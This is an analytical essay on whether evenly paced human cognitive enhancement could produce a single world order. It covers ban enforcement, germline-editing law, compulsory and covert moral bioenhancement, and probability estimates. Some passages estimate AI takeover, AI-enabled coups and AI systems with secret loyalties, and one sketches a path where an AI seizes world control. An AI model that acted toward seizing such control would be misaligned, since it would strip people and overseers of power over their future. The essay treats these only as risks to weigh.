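Synchronised enhancement needs people to stay roughly level for decades, and some of them won't want to. Suppose a safe treatment raises a child's IQ by 15 points, and governments agree to introduce it everywhere over 20 years. A rich country has enough clinics to finish in five. Some of its parents want to pay for a stronger treatment that is still in trials, while a religious community elsewhere refuses any treatment. If nobody intervenes, enhancement will go ahead unevenly. To keep it synchronised, someone has to stop the rich country from moving faster and the parents from buying the stronger treatment, and perhaps also pressure the religious community to accept treatment, so a path that was supposed to avoid force may need it.

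A temporary limit would let everyone go ahead with enhancement, but no faster than an agreed rate. Somebody would have to measure each country's progress and decide when to raise the limit. A permanent ban is easier to state, but it has to hold for as long as anyone knows how to enhance people, and it means giving up the hope that more intelligent people would unite. Compulsory enhancement is the most intrusive, because it is forced on people who only want to be left alone.

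Any of these rules also has to define enhancement. Most people who want to ban it would still allow therapy, but Bostrom and Roache argue in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* (2008) that the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose a woman's natural cognitive ability is two standard deviations above average and a neurological disease lowers it by one. Curing her is therapy, though she is above average even with the disease. A healthy man who starts two standard deviations below average and gains one has been enhanced, but he is still below average. They also ask whether a gene carried by a fifth of the population and associated with slightly lower intelligence counts as a disease.

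Keeping enhancement synchronised depends more on the level people reach than on whether their treatment counts as therapy. But a rule against exceeding a certain level would forbid treating a woman whose cure would take her above it, and few doctors would obey that rule.

### Competition without anyone to enjoy it

Even if every country enhanced its people at the same speed, competition might push them all in a bad direction. The main source of this worry is Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Bostrom argues that we can't assume evolution will keep producing things we value just because it has produced minds, language and culture so far. This past success is weak evidence of what evolution usually produces, because anyone who considers the question must belong to a species that evolution made intelligent.

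In his first scenario, people have uploaded their minds to computers and can buy mental abilities from outside. Someone doing accounts no longer needs to know arithmetic, because a specialised module does it better. Other modules handle language, and eventually decisions about the person's own life. The most competitive arrangement might be a collection of modules that trade with one another and include no conscious beings. Such a society could be richer and more advanced than ours and yet contain no one whose welfare mattered.

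In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but have no fun. Humour, music, games, love and idle conversation may have helped our ancestors survive or attract mates, but they might be a waste of time in an economy of copied minds. If minds that worked all day at dull tasks earned more and could afford more copies of themselves, they would gradually outnumber the rest.

Bostrom calls beings with the kinds of lives we value "eudaemonic" agents, from the Greek word for flourishing. He considers whether they might survive anyway. People sometimes enjoy extravagant displays, such as art or fine clothes, because these show abilities that are hard to fake. But advanced minds might prove their abilities using fewer resources, for instance by letting others inspect them. He also distinguishes dying out from being outnumbered. If property rights held, eudaemonic agents might live comfortably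 on their savings while others grew faster and came to own nearly everything else.

The later sections of the paper describe two possible responses. People could check copied minds for errors to stop non-eudaemonic agents from arising, much as Finnveden's imagined institution would check its stored goals. This would address accidental changes, but some people would choose to change because it paid. A government could alter that incentive by taxing the non-stop workers and subsidising those who kept their hobbies and friendships, so that a good life was no longer a disadvantage.

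A single country could not keep this up, because its taxes would slow its growth and a rival without them would outgrow it. Bostrom concludes that if competition leads to these outcomes, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent them, and that controlling evolution in this way requires a singleton. The singleton would also have to form before fast-growing groups left for distant star systems, because after that it could no longer tax them.

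The conclusion is partly a matter of definition, since Bostrom would count a permanent and effective alliance of the leading powers as a singleton. His argument therefore supports a world state less than it may seem to, but it rules out any arrangement that a major power can leave. The argument also depends on the claim that good lives are uncompetitive. A mind that enjoys its work may well do it better, and a conscious mind may have abilities that a set of modules lacks. Nobody knows enough about either question to say how likely the two scenarios are.

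### Whether only a singleton can stop value drift

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the long-term risks of AI, made a similar argument in an online debate. He was concerned about value drift, a gradual change in what people or their successors care about. He meant the values of humanity as a whole, which can change even if no one changes their mind, because some people gain wealth and influence faster than others.

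When a new kind of AI becomes available, people with complicated values need time to make sure it will respect those values. People who want something simple, such as filling the universe with as much pleasure as possible, or who care only about the next few years, can use it at once. Wei Dai expected AI to improve in spurts, each requiring new safety work that nobody could do beforehand, so people with complicated values would fall further behind each time. Even if nobody stole what they already owned, their share of the future would shrink, and he thought only a singleton could prevent this.

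His critic replied that a singleton and value drift are mostly separate subjects. He thought the real task is to pass on values that are hard to write down, and that people might learn to do this without a world government. He conceded that a singleton would help, because it could block a dangerous technology until people were ready. But he argued that a singleton would help in this way with every dangerous technology, including early explosives, and that this does not show that nothing else would work. He preferred to speed up safety research, and tentatively favoured anything that brought that research forward twice as much as it brought AI forward.

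The disagreement depends largely on whether caution delays people once or slows them permanently. Suppose two equally rich groups grow at 5 percent a year, and the careful one loses two years of growth at the start. Its share of their combined wealth falls from 50 to about 48 percent and stays there. If caution instead cuts the careful group's growth to 4 percent a year, its share falls to 28 percent after a century and below 1 percent after 500 years.

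Wei Dai's spurts would make the loss recur, which supports his argument. But at 4 percent annual growth, the careful group would still be 50 times richer after a century than at the start. Whether the loss is a disaster depends on whether the group's members want a good life or a large share of the universe, and on whether the richer group keeps respecting their property. The critic is right that Wei Dai has not shown that a singleton is necessary, but the critic's alternative is only a hope until safety work costs little.

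Enhanced people could drift in the same way. If parents competed to have successful children, they might choose ambition and endurance over contentment. A rule that kept everyone equally intelligent would not prevent this.

### When a ban holds

Suppose governments decide to limit enhancement. A simple model shows what enforcement would require. An actor who breaks the ban gains a prize G if nobody stops him. If the authorities catch him in time, which happens with probability p, he gets no prize and suffers a penalty F. Cheating is a bad bet when the expected punishment exceeds the expected gain:

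p × F > (1 − p) × G

The ban therefore deters him only if p > G / (G + F). The next table sets the penalty at 10. All the figures in this model are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for enhancement.

| Prize for successful cheating | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

A prize of 1 might be a slightly more talented child, and a prize of 1,000 might be a decisive strategic advantage. Governments could try to offset a large prize with a harsher penalty, but a person can lose only so much. A penalty is also useless against a cheater who has become too powerful to punish, so inspectors have to find him before he succeeds.

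Fear that others will cheat makes the ban harder to enforce. Suppose the prize for cheating and the penalty for being caught are both 10, so that a 50 percent chance of being caught is just enough to deter cheating. Now suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that a rival will cheat successfully, and that falling behind would mean a loss of 100. Successful cheating still brings the government 10, but it also avoids an expected loss of 50, so the chance of being caught has to rise to 86 percent to deter it.

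The number of potential cheaters also matters. If 200 independent actors each have a 99 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, each actor would have to be about 99.95 percent likely to comply. Even this may not be enough if the risk recurs, because a ban with a 90 percent chance of holding each year has only a 12 percent chance of holding for the 20 years that enhanced children need to grow up.

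The assumption of independence is doubtful. If all 200 actors always made the same choice, the chance of full compliance would be 99 percent instead of 13 percent. For real governments, the chance would fall between these figures, because they share scientific advice and watch how others treat the first violator. Severe punishment may persuade the rest to comply, but if the first violator goes unpunished, many may follow, and a ban that looked secure could collapse within a few years.

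The actors also differ in capability. Perhaps only ten countries could run a serious enhancement programme. If each were 99 percent reliable, there would be a 90 percent chance that none of them cheats. But the relevant actors might instead be thousands of private clinics.

A single violation is also not always a disaster. A clinic that secretly enhances 50 babies doesn't threaten the balance of power, and the authorities have about 20 years to respond before those babies become scientists or generals. The 13 percent figure is therefore most alarming for technologies that could let a single cheater dominate quickly, such as superintelligence or uploading. Embryo selection is slow enough for a ban to achieve much of its purpose despite some violations.

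### The bans that already exist

Heritable genome editing, also called germline editing, is the best test of whether bans on enhancement work. The main treaty is the Oviedo Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1997. Its Article 13 allows interventions in the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if they don't aim to change the genome of any descendants. According to *Heritable human genome editing*, the traditional view is that international human rights law as a whole prohibits such editing. *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* notes that the Convention is unusual among binding human rights treaties because it addresses the human species as well as individuals and society.

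The Convention binds only the roughly 30 states that have ratified it, and neither Britain nor Germany has signed. National laws cover much of the gap. Françoise Baylis and colleagues examined the policies of 96 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. No country explicitly allowed it. In the United States, a clause in the annual budget stops the drug regulator from considering applications for such work, and Congress has to keep renewing it.

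In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. China then had only non-binding guidelines against this, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the legal scholar Henry Greely, reports that He served three years in prison and has returned to gene-editing research without government support.

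The case is not very reassuring about detection. He revealed what he had done because he wanted fame, and by then the twins had been born. Parents or governments who wanted more intelligent children would have no reason to announce it. Punishing him may still have deterred others, since nobody has publicly confirmed any further births of this kind.

Under the deterrence model, another possible explanation is that the bans have held because few people have had much reason to break them. Couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually test their embryos instead of editing them, and editing for intelligence would currently bring a tiny and risky gain.

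In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on editing the human germline. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) gives their reasons: the technique is unsafe, there is no compelling medical need, and the world lacks the regulations and ethical consensus to proceed. They want stronger legal prohibitions, no money or academic credit for unsanctioned work, and restrictions on equipment and materials. The statement has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes.

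The same organisations repeated the call that November after news reports about companies that wanted to normalise heritable editing. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) asks for international cooperation to stop patients from travelling to countries with weaker rules. It also says that no one should proceed without long-term safety data from several generations of primates. Macaques take about four years to mature, so three generations would take at least 12 years, and a ten-year moratorium would have to be extended if these data were required before it ended.

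Most of the support for today's bans comes from doubts about safety. If gene editing became safe, many of the scientists and doctors who now support a ban would lose their main reason for it, while parents and governments would gain a reason to want the technology. A limit meant to keep enhancement synchronised would have to start then, so it can't rely on the present consensus.

### A treaty to protect the species

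*Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) proposes a worldwide treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Countries that joined would have to ban anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one with intentional heritable modifications, using criminal law if necessary. They would also have to regulate fertility clinics and embryo laboratories, and they could not sign with reservations. The paper also proposes two new international crimes, one for starting each kind of pregnancy.

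Their main argument is that only a body representing everyone on the planet should decide whether to redesign humanity, because the decision concerns everyone. No scientist or company, they say, has the moral authority to do it, any more than to design a lethal virus. They name the United Nations as the only current candidate. The ban has to be international because scientists can move their laboratories to another country. It would also shift the burden of proof, since anyone who wanted to edit embryos would first have to persuade the world to change the law. They fear that a new human species or subspecies could easily lead to genocide or slavery.

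Annas and colleagues admit that monitoring and enforcement may be the hardest part, and they leave the details to later negotiations. They suggest a broadly representative body that could announce and denounce violators. Denunciation would hurt a university researcher who needs grants and colleagues, but it would matter much less to a government that expected its next generation to outperform everyone else's. In a footnote, they mention Gregory Stock's objection that such a treaty would be unenforceable because every nation could profit by defecting and capturing the market, but they don't answer it there. The profit Stock describes is the prize in the deterrence model.

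The treaty would also miss embryo selection, the most practical method of enhancement. This method chooses among unmodified embryos, so neither the draft nor Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention clearly forbids it. Adults could also use drugs or brain implants without affecting their descendants. To keep human abilities roughly equal, the treaty would have to cover much more.

Governments have already failed to agree on a narrower treaty. France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against human cloning, and almost no country wanted to defend cloning babies, but governments disagreed about whether to ban cloning for medical research as well. After two years, the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). McCook's *UN bans reproductive cloning*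 reports that in 2005 the committee narrowly backed a non-binding declaration, whose wording one diplomat called intentionally ambiguous. If governments couldn't agree on a treaty against something nearly all of them opposed, they would find it much harder to agree on limiting something many of them wanted.

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* opposes bans of this kind. It replies to the people he calls bioconservatives, who want global bans on promising enhancements because they fear a slide into something less than human. He thinks a war between the enhanced and the unenhanced is unlikely because people would have many enhancements in varying degrees, with no clear line between two camps. He observes that the tallest 90 percent of the population don't gang up on the shortest tenth, although they already could.

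This is a good answer for a single country with working courts. It is weaker when whole countries differ, because tall people have no army or foreign ministry, while the citizens of an enhanced country would have both. His comparison is therefore weakest for the danger that synchrony is meant to prevent.

Unlike Annas and colleagues, Bostrom (2003), in *Human Genetic Enhancements*, places the burden of proof on anyone who wants a ban or moratorium. He argues that each day of delay deprives people of health and abilities they could have had and prolongs suffering from preventable diseases, so supporters of a ban or moratorium must show that it does enough good to justify this harm. He also argues that heritable changes are reversible, since later generations could edit them again with better technology. He makes an exception for changes to people's motives, because descendants made content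 with a shallow life might never want to change back, which could make the change permanent.

The two positions conflict less over a temporary limit than over a permanent ban. A ten-year delay does some harm, but it may prevent a mistake that frightened or complacent descendants would never correct. A permanent ban repeats that harm in every generation. Bostrom's papers are also in tension with each other. He wants parents to have considerable freedom to enhance their children, but his argument about evolution implies that a world authority might one day have to restrict some of those parents' choices.

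### Making people better whether they like it or not

If enhancement stays voluntary, some people will refuse. Persson and Savulescu, who devised the God Machine thought experiment, argued in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) that this might be intolerable for moral enhancement. They start from the fact that it is easier to do great harm than great good. One person can kill thousands with a bomb, but hardly anyone gets the chance to save thousands. As science advances, more people will be able to cause a catastrophe, and one of them would be enough. Raising intelligence speeds up science, so on its own it could increase the risk.

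They argued that human morality is poorly suited to this. It evolved in small groups, so we care most about people near us and the immediate future, and feel less responsible for harm we fail to prevent than for harm we cause. They therefore wanted research into moral enhancement to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They thought such enhancement should be compulsory if it became safe and effective, like education or fluoride in the water supply, because the people who most needed it would be the least likely to take it.

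If the earlier steps are right, the last one is hard to dispute. Voluntary moral enhancement would mostly attract people who were already conscientious, and a treatment that missed the one potential mass murderer in a million would do little to prevent mass murder.

But no such treatment exists, and early experiments show how hard it would be to design one. In a 2010 experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues, a drug that raises serotonin levels made volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, and also less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game. A population that hurt fewer people but tolerated more unfair treatment would not obviously be safer. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that oxytocin, a hormone often associated with trust, made Dutch men favour their own group, which in a world of rival states is close to the opposite of what Persson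 and Savulescu want.

The philosopher Vojin Rakić objects that Persson and Savulescu care too much about survival and too little about freedom. He prefers voluntary moral enhancement that the state encourages, for example with tax breaks. This avoids forcing anyone, but tax breaks are unlikely to persuade terrorists to undergo enhancement.

If nearly everyone's morality is defective, so is the morality of the officials who would choose the drug. They might well consider obedience a virtue and choose a drug that promotes it. Treating the officials first would not solve this problem, because someone untreated would have to choose their treatment.

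Parker Crutchfield took the proposal further in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019). He argues that if moral enhancement should be compulsory, people shouldn't know they are receiving it, though he doesn't argue that it should be compulsory. He treats it as a matter of public health because the aim is to protect the whole population from a catastrophe. An open programme would have to find people who refused and treat them by force, whereas a secret one could put the drug in the water. No one would resist or go to prison for it, and everyone would receive the same treatment. He concludes that a secret programme would be better for liberty, equality and even autonomy, and would also produce better results.

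Alexander Zambrano replied that moral enhancement may not be a public health matter, and that a secret programme would not respect people's autonomy better than an open one. He seems right about autonomy. Someone who is forced to take a drug at least knows what has happened and can protest, sue or vote against the government, whereas someone who drinks it unknowingly can do none of these. Crutchfield's programme would avoid visible force by preventing the opposition that makes force necessary.

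Crutchfield's argument can also be reversed. If compulsory moral enhancement should be covert, and secretly drugging the population is unacceptable, then compulsory moral enhancement is also unacceptable. Many readers will find this more convincing than his own conclusion.

Secrecy would create practical problems too. Voters can't approve a programme they don't know about, and thousands of engineers, chemists and doctors would have to keep quiet for decades. If one of them talked, people might stop trusting their water, vaccines and government. The programme would also need to cover every country, because otherwise the gentler populations would lose out to their neighbours. A body that could secretly medicate the whole world would already be very close to a singleton.

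Mandates to enhance intelligence face fewer objections about motives but just as many about force. One argument for them, like the argument for vaccination, is that anyone who refuses a safe treatment puts others at risk, because foolish decisions lose other people money and sometimes kill them. But unlike an unvaccinated person, who can infect a stranger, an unenhanced person is only as dangerous as people have always been. A mandate might also create capable enemies, since people who gladly took the treatment could use their new intelligence to fight the government for forcing it on others.

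Bostrom opposes mandates for the foreseeable future, except perhaps in extreme cases with no alternative, because many parents have deep religious or moral objections to enhancement. But he also objects to banning enhancement for the sake of equality. If the state may restrict parents' choices to keep children equal, it could just as well require enhancement for every child, which would prevent the inequality and also provide the benefits. Anyone who thinks reproductive freedom is important enough to rule out a mandate should think it rules out a ban too.

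The comparison is inexact because a mandate requires doctors to do something to an unwilling person's body or embryos, while a ban only stops them from doing something. Most legal systems treat forced intervention as the more serious intrusion. But Bostrom is right that equality by itself doesn't favour the ban.

### Paying for everyone

Governments could influence enhancement without forbidding or requiring it. Bostrom suggests subsidising enhancements that help other people as well as the child, and providing them free to poor families, as states do with schooling. He would discourage enhancements that bring only a competitive advantage, such as added height. A taller boy may earn more as an adult, but if everybody grew two inches, nobody would be better off. A progressive tax on consumption might reduce spending on such enhancements.

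Intelligence is partly like health, which is good for people regardless of what others have, and partly like height, which helps people who have more of it than others. A cleverer engineer designs a better bridge, but she also takes a job that someone else would have had. Bostrom thinks there is a case for subsidising enhancement if the benefits to others outweigh the losses. Relative ability matters much more between military rivals than between neighbours. A government might welcome a cure for cancer from enhanced foreign scientists and still fear their weapons research.

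Annas and colleagues dismiss equal access as "pie in the sky". They wrote in 2002 that fewer than ten percent of the world's people had contemporary medical care, and thought it unreasonable even to discuss equal access to genetic alterations until everyone had such care. Bostrom is more hopeful, partly because single-gene diseases may be easier to fix than intelligence is to raise. In that case, the technology would first help those with the worst genetic luck, reducing inequality. Annas and colleagues' objection is still strong for complicated treatments that require IVF, but weaker for a cheap pill.

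Free access would not keep everyone level, even if it worked perfectly. Suppose embryo selection adds 7.3 points per generation, the figure for choosing among ten embryos with the 2026 predictor, and the same families refuse it every time. After three generations, those families would be about 22 points behind. Marriages between the two groups would narrow the gap, but a community that refuses for religious reasons may also marry within itself. The great-grandchildren of those who first refused would then be at a large disadvantage they had not chosen, even though each generation of parents had refused freely.

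Sharing also makes a limit on pace easier to enforce. A country that can get every approved treatment for free gains less by developing one secretly, and has less reason to fear that its rivals will leave it behind. In the deterrence model, if sharing cut the prize from 100 to 10, the required chance of catching a cheater would fall from 91 percent to 50 percent. But the leading country would have to give away its advantage and pay for clinics in countries it regards as rivals. It might do so if it believed its lead was temporary, but it would need some other reason if it expected to stay ahead.

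## How likely each path is

Nobody appears to have published a probability that synchronised enhancement will lead to a singleton. Published estimates exist for AI takeovers, world governments and lasting dictatorships, but these outcomes only partly overlap with a singleton. The estimates also cover periods ranging from 30 years to the whole of the future, so comparing them can be misleading.

Bostrom gives the broadest estimate. He thinks his singleton hypothesis is more likely true than false, but he set no date, and the hypothesis covers every kind of singleton, whether it begins by force or by consent. So someone could agree with him and still think both paths very unlikely this century.

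### Caplan's argument

The economist Bryan Caplan estimated the chance of a much narrower outcome in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more (quoted in Econlib, 2008). He admits that this involves guesswork.

Caplan's argument starts from the short lives of past totalitarian regimes. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In an extract on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether this was inherent to totalitarianism or just luck. He thinks the answer depends mainly on succession, because a regime lasts only if its next leaders believe in it as firmly as the last ones did. While freer countries exist, future leaders who see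 how people live there may lose faith, but a regime that isolates its future leaders will fall behind its rivals.

A world government would have no rivals and therefore no dilemma. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that makes succession easier. He especially worries that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes will persuade countries to unite. A reader commented on the extract that a world despot would also lack a foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. That is true, but despots can find enemies at home, as Stalin did.

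Caplan also estimated how the risk would change under various conditions, which 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it as they like | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
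| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two figures imply that Caplan put the chance of a single world state within a thousand years at no more than about 20 percent. At 20 percent, even if the risk in every other case were only 0.1 percent, the overall risk would be 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 5 percent. A higher probability would push the total above his estimate.

Keeping everyone's enhancement at the same pace would take extensive regulation, and Caplan thinks regulating genetic screening would more than triple the risk compared with leaving parents free to choose. His figures are about screening for personality, so they may not apply to a government that controlled only intelligence.

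### What other people have estimated

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours has estimated the risk of stable totalitarianism. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on world government, *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* For AI takeover, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about extinction and disempowerment in a 2023 survey, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers. Tom Davidson, who also criticised Plan A, estimates the chance that people will use AI to carry out a coup in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025). Kokotajlo gave his figures in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published. A small play-money prediction market covers the claim *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*.

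| Source | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Someone uses technology to entrench totalitarian rule | About the next century | 0.3% |
| Metaculus | One government rules 80% of Earth's population and economy | By 2100 | 6–7% |
| Grace's survey | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
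| Davidson | AI-enabled coup | Next 30 years | 10% |
| Kokotajlo | AIs turn on people | Under current conditions | More than 50% |
| Kokotajlo | The United States and China make a deal something like Plan A | No date | 5–20% |
| Play-money market | One superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before there is a second | No date in the question | 64% |

Most of the gap between Caplan's 5 percent and the 0.3 percent from 80,000 Hours comes from the different periods they cover. If the risk is the same in every century, 5 percent over a thousand years is about 0.5 percent per century. An older version of the 80,000 Hours page described Caplan's figure as the risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism and put the true risk much lower, though Caplan required it to last only a thousand years. The two estimates also cover different outcomes, because the 80,000 Hours list of routes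 includes a regime that entrenches itself in one large country and leaves the rest of the world alone.

The Metaculus question also doesn't match the definition of a singleton. A government that ruled 80 percent of humanity would not be a singleton if the rest had enough nuclear weapons to resist it, while a controlling AI might be one without being a government. Metaculus showed a forecast of 6 percent from 145 people in December 2024, and 7 percent by October 2025.

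A coup would not necessarily produce a singleton either. The Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025), the original interview with Davidson, covers dangers such as AI systems with secret loyalties and the rapid automation of armies. Someone could seize a medium-sized country this way and still have powerful neighbours. A coup in the leading country in AI would be more likely to affect the whole world.

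Estimates also depend heavily on whom researchers ask. Before a public event at Harvard about AI risk, the median member of the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among the AI researchers in Grace's survey. People who worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event, and the two surveys were more than two years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of experts may include too many optimists about AI's potential, and that the wording of a question substantially changes the answers. It also notes that the experts' median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and 2023. Forecasts that change this much in a year should be given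 wide ranges.

### From bands to a world state

Bostrom's main historical evidence is the trend towards larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states, and now regional alliances and international bodies. Extrapolating this trend leads to a singleton. According to Carneiro's *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), villages stayed independent until about 5000 BC and then began to merge at an increasing pace. *More People and Yet Fewer States* says the number of separate tribes and states has since fallen from tens of thousands to a few hundred, even though the world population grew from 10 million to 8 billion.

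The trend towards fewer states is slow. In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) use an "effective number" of states that gives large ones more weight. The usual formula is one divided by the sum of the squares of each state's share. If one state had half the world's people and ten others had a twentieth each, the effective number would be 1 / (0.25 + 10 × 0.0025), or 3.6 instead of 11. They find that the effective number has fallen exponentially for 5,000 years, and would reach one around the year 3700 by area and 5000 by population. In *How Top States Have Become Larger*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) extrapolate the growth of the largest empires and get a single state around 4400. So even if the trend continues, it gives little reason to expect a singleton by 2100.

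Empires also break up. At their peaks, the British Empire had about a quarter of the world's land and people, and the Mongols had about 20 percent of the land and 30 percent of the people. Today no state has much more than a tenth of the land or a fifth of the people. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* argues that large states have always risen and fallen, but that occasional upward sweeps have produced bigger ones. *Upward Sweeps in The Historical Evolution* (2005) concludes that this pattern will "probably eventually" lead to a world state. That is a reasonable argument over thousands of years, but the British Empire had a smaller share of the world's people than the Mongols had more than 600 years earlier, so by that measure the upward trend has been weak for a long time.

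Another objection is that the number of states has risen since 1945. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, largely because colonies became independent. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* replies that decolonisation extended a single system of states to the whole globe, and that international political organisations have grown in importance since the Napoleonic Wars. A singleton could have 193 member states. But the last step in Bostrom's sequence differs from the earlier ones, because nation states absorbed city-states, whereas international bodies mostly depend on states for money and soldiers. The same source also suggests that the trend may have "hit a wall", because no existing state is large enough to replace the declining United States as the leading power.

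A world state would also have no outside rival to unite against. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* discusses theories in which large societies formed because warfare favoured groups that could cooperate on a larger scale. If these theories are right, humanity as a whole lacks the pressure that formed earlier large societies. A commenter on Overcoming Bias similarly expected factions to form inside any world government, because people define themselves against enemies. Bostrom would answer that a catastrophe could take the place of an enemy, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Both organisations were fairly weak, so producing a singleton might take a much worse catastrophe.

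Warfare could still explain how two remaining blocs became one, since each would be the other's rival until one won. The historical argument therefore supports a coercive path more than a consent-based one. Caplan argues that a world state would also last longer because it would have no rivals.

A singleton may also be possible only for a limited time. In *A Future World Order* (Splice Today, 2024), Kenneth Silber doubts that one will form, because people may settle in space or alter themselves so differently that no single system could govern them. He notes that new sects and cults form more often than they merge. If independent colonies spread out of reach before Earth unites, the singleton that Bostrom expects "eventually" may never form.

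### Building an estimate for each path

One way to estimate a path's probability is to list the events that must all happen, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. All the numbers in the next two tables are invented to show the method. The last two columns show how the final result changes when one estimate moves to the bottom or top of its range and the others stay the same.

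The AI path means that a singleton forms by 2100 because someone, or an AI itself, gains a decisive lead and uses it.

| Step | Estimate | Range | Result at bottom of range | Result at top of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can take over its own research | 90% | 70–95% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Progress then speeds up enough to create a huge lead | 40% | 10–70% | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| One party keeps the lead until it is decisive | 30% | 10–60% | 1.1% | 6.5% |
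| That party tries to control the world | 50% | 20–80% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| It succeeds | 60% | 30–90% | 1.6% | 4.9% |

Multiplying the estimates gives 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3.2 percent. The result is 0.04 percent if every estimate is at the bottom of its range and 29 percent if every estimate is at the top.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives no probabilities, but it explains what several of these steps depend on. The leading project gains more power if AI progress is faster, lasts longer and relies less on outsiders. Forethought, like Shulman, expects governments to take over any private company with such a lead. Rivals might restrain a leading state by threatening war or by withholding parts needed to make chips. Restraining the leader is harder if it is a coalition that includes the whole chip supply chain.

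The result depends most on whether progress speeds up enough, because that step has the largest ratio between the top and bottom of its range. It could change the result by a factor of seven, so the dispute between Thorstad and Bostrom matters more than whether AI can eventually do research. Whether one party can keep its lead matters almost as much as the speed-up.

On the enhancement path, a singleton forms by 2100 because people everywhere become much more intelligent at about the same pace and then unite without force.

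| Step | Estimate | Range | Result at bottom of range | Result at top of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not settle the world order first | 30% | 5–70% | 0.01% | 0.17% |
| Somebody develops a safe method with large effects | 60% | 30–90% | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Nearly the whole world adopts it in time | 10% | 2–30% | 0.01% | 0.22% |
| No group gains a dominating lead | 40% | 10–70% | 0.02% | 0.13% |
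| Enhanced people freely form one order | 10% | 1–40% | 0.007% | 0.29% |

The product is about 0.07 percent, or one in 1,400. It would be about one in three million if every estimate were at the bottom of its range, and 5 percent if every estimate were at the top. The estimate for the final agreement affects the product most, because nobody has studied people who are so much more intelligent. Adoption is also very uncertain, and 10 percent may be too high, since Kokotajlo thought mass enhancement on this scale was very unlikely within 60 years, even under a global ban on AI.

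On these numbers, the AI path is about 45 times more likely than the enhancement path. The exact ratio isn't meaningful, but the order is hard to reverse. If the estimates for adoption and the final agreement were both at the top of their ranges, the probability of the enhancement path would still be only 0.9 percent. Raising the estimate for the first step to the top of its range as well would bring it to 2 percent. Unlike the AI path, the enhancement path has to wait for AI to be held back and for children to grow up.

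The enhancement path would remain very unlikely even with a later deadline. By 2300, the chance of developing a method might be 90 percent and the chance of near-universal adoption 50 percent. But if there were a 90 percent chance that AI settled the matter first, the overall chance of the enhancement path would be 0.18 percent.

### How these calculations mislead

People often estimate the chance of each step separately and multiply the results, which gives too low an answer when the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that holding AI back, getting the whole world to adopt enhancement and keeping everyone level all depend on how well states cooperate. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance of a cooperative world, in which each step has an 80 percent chance of success, and that in any other world each has a 5 percent chance. Each step then has a 20 percent chance overall,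 and multiplying the three gives 0.8 percent. The correct chance that all three succeed is about 10 percent.

Dependence between steps can also make a path less likely. A body strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere for 70 years might itself be a singleton, and states might have had to create it by force. In that case, completing the first step of the enhancement path would make a free agreement at the end less likely.

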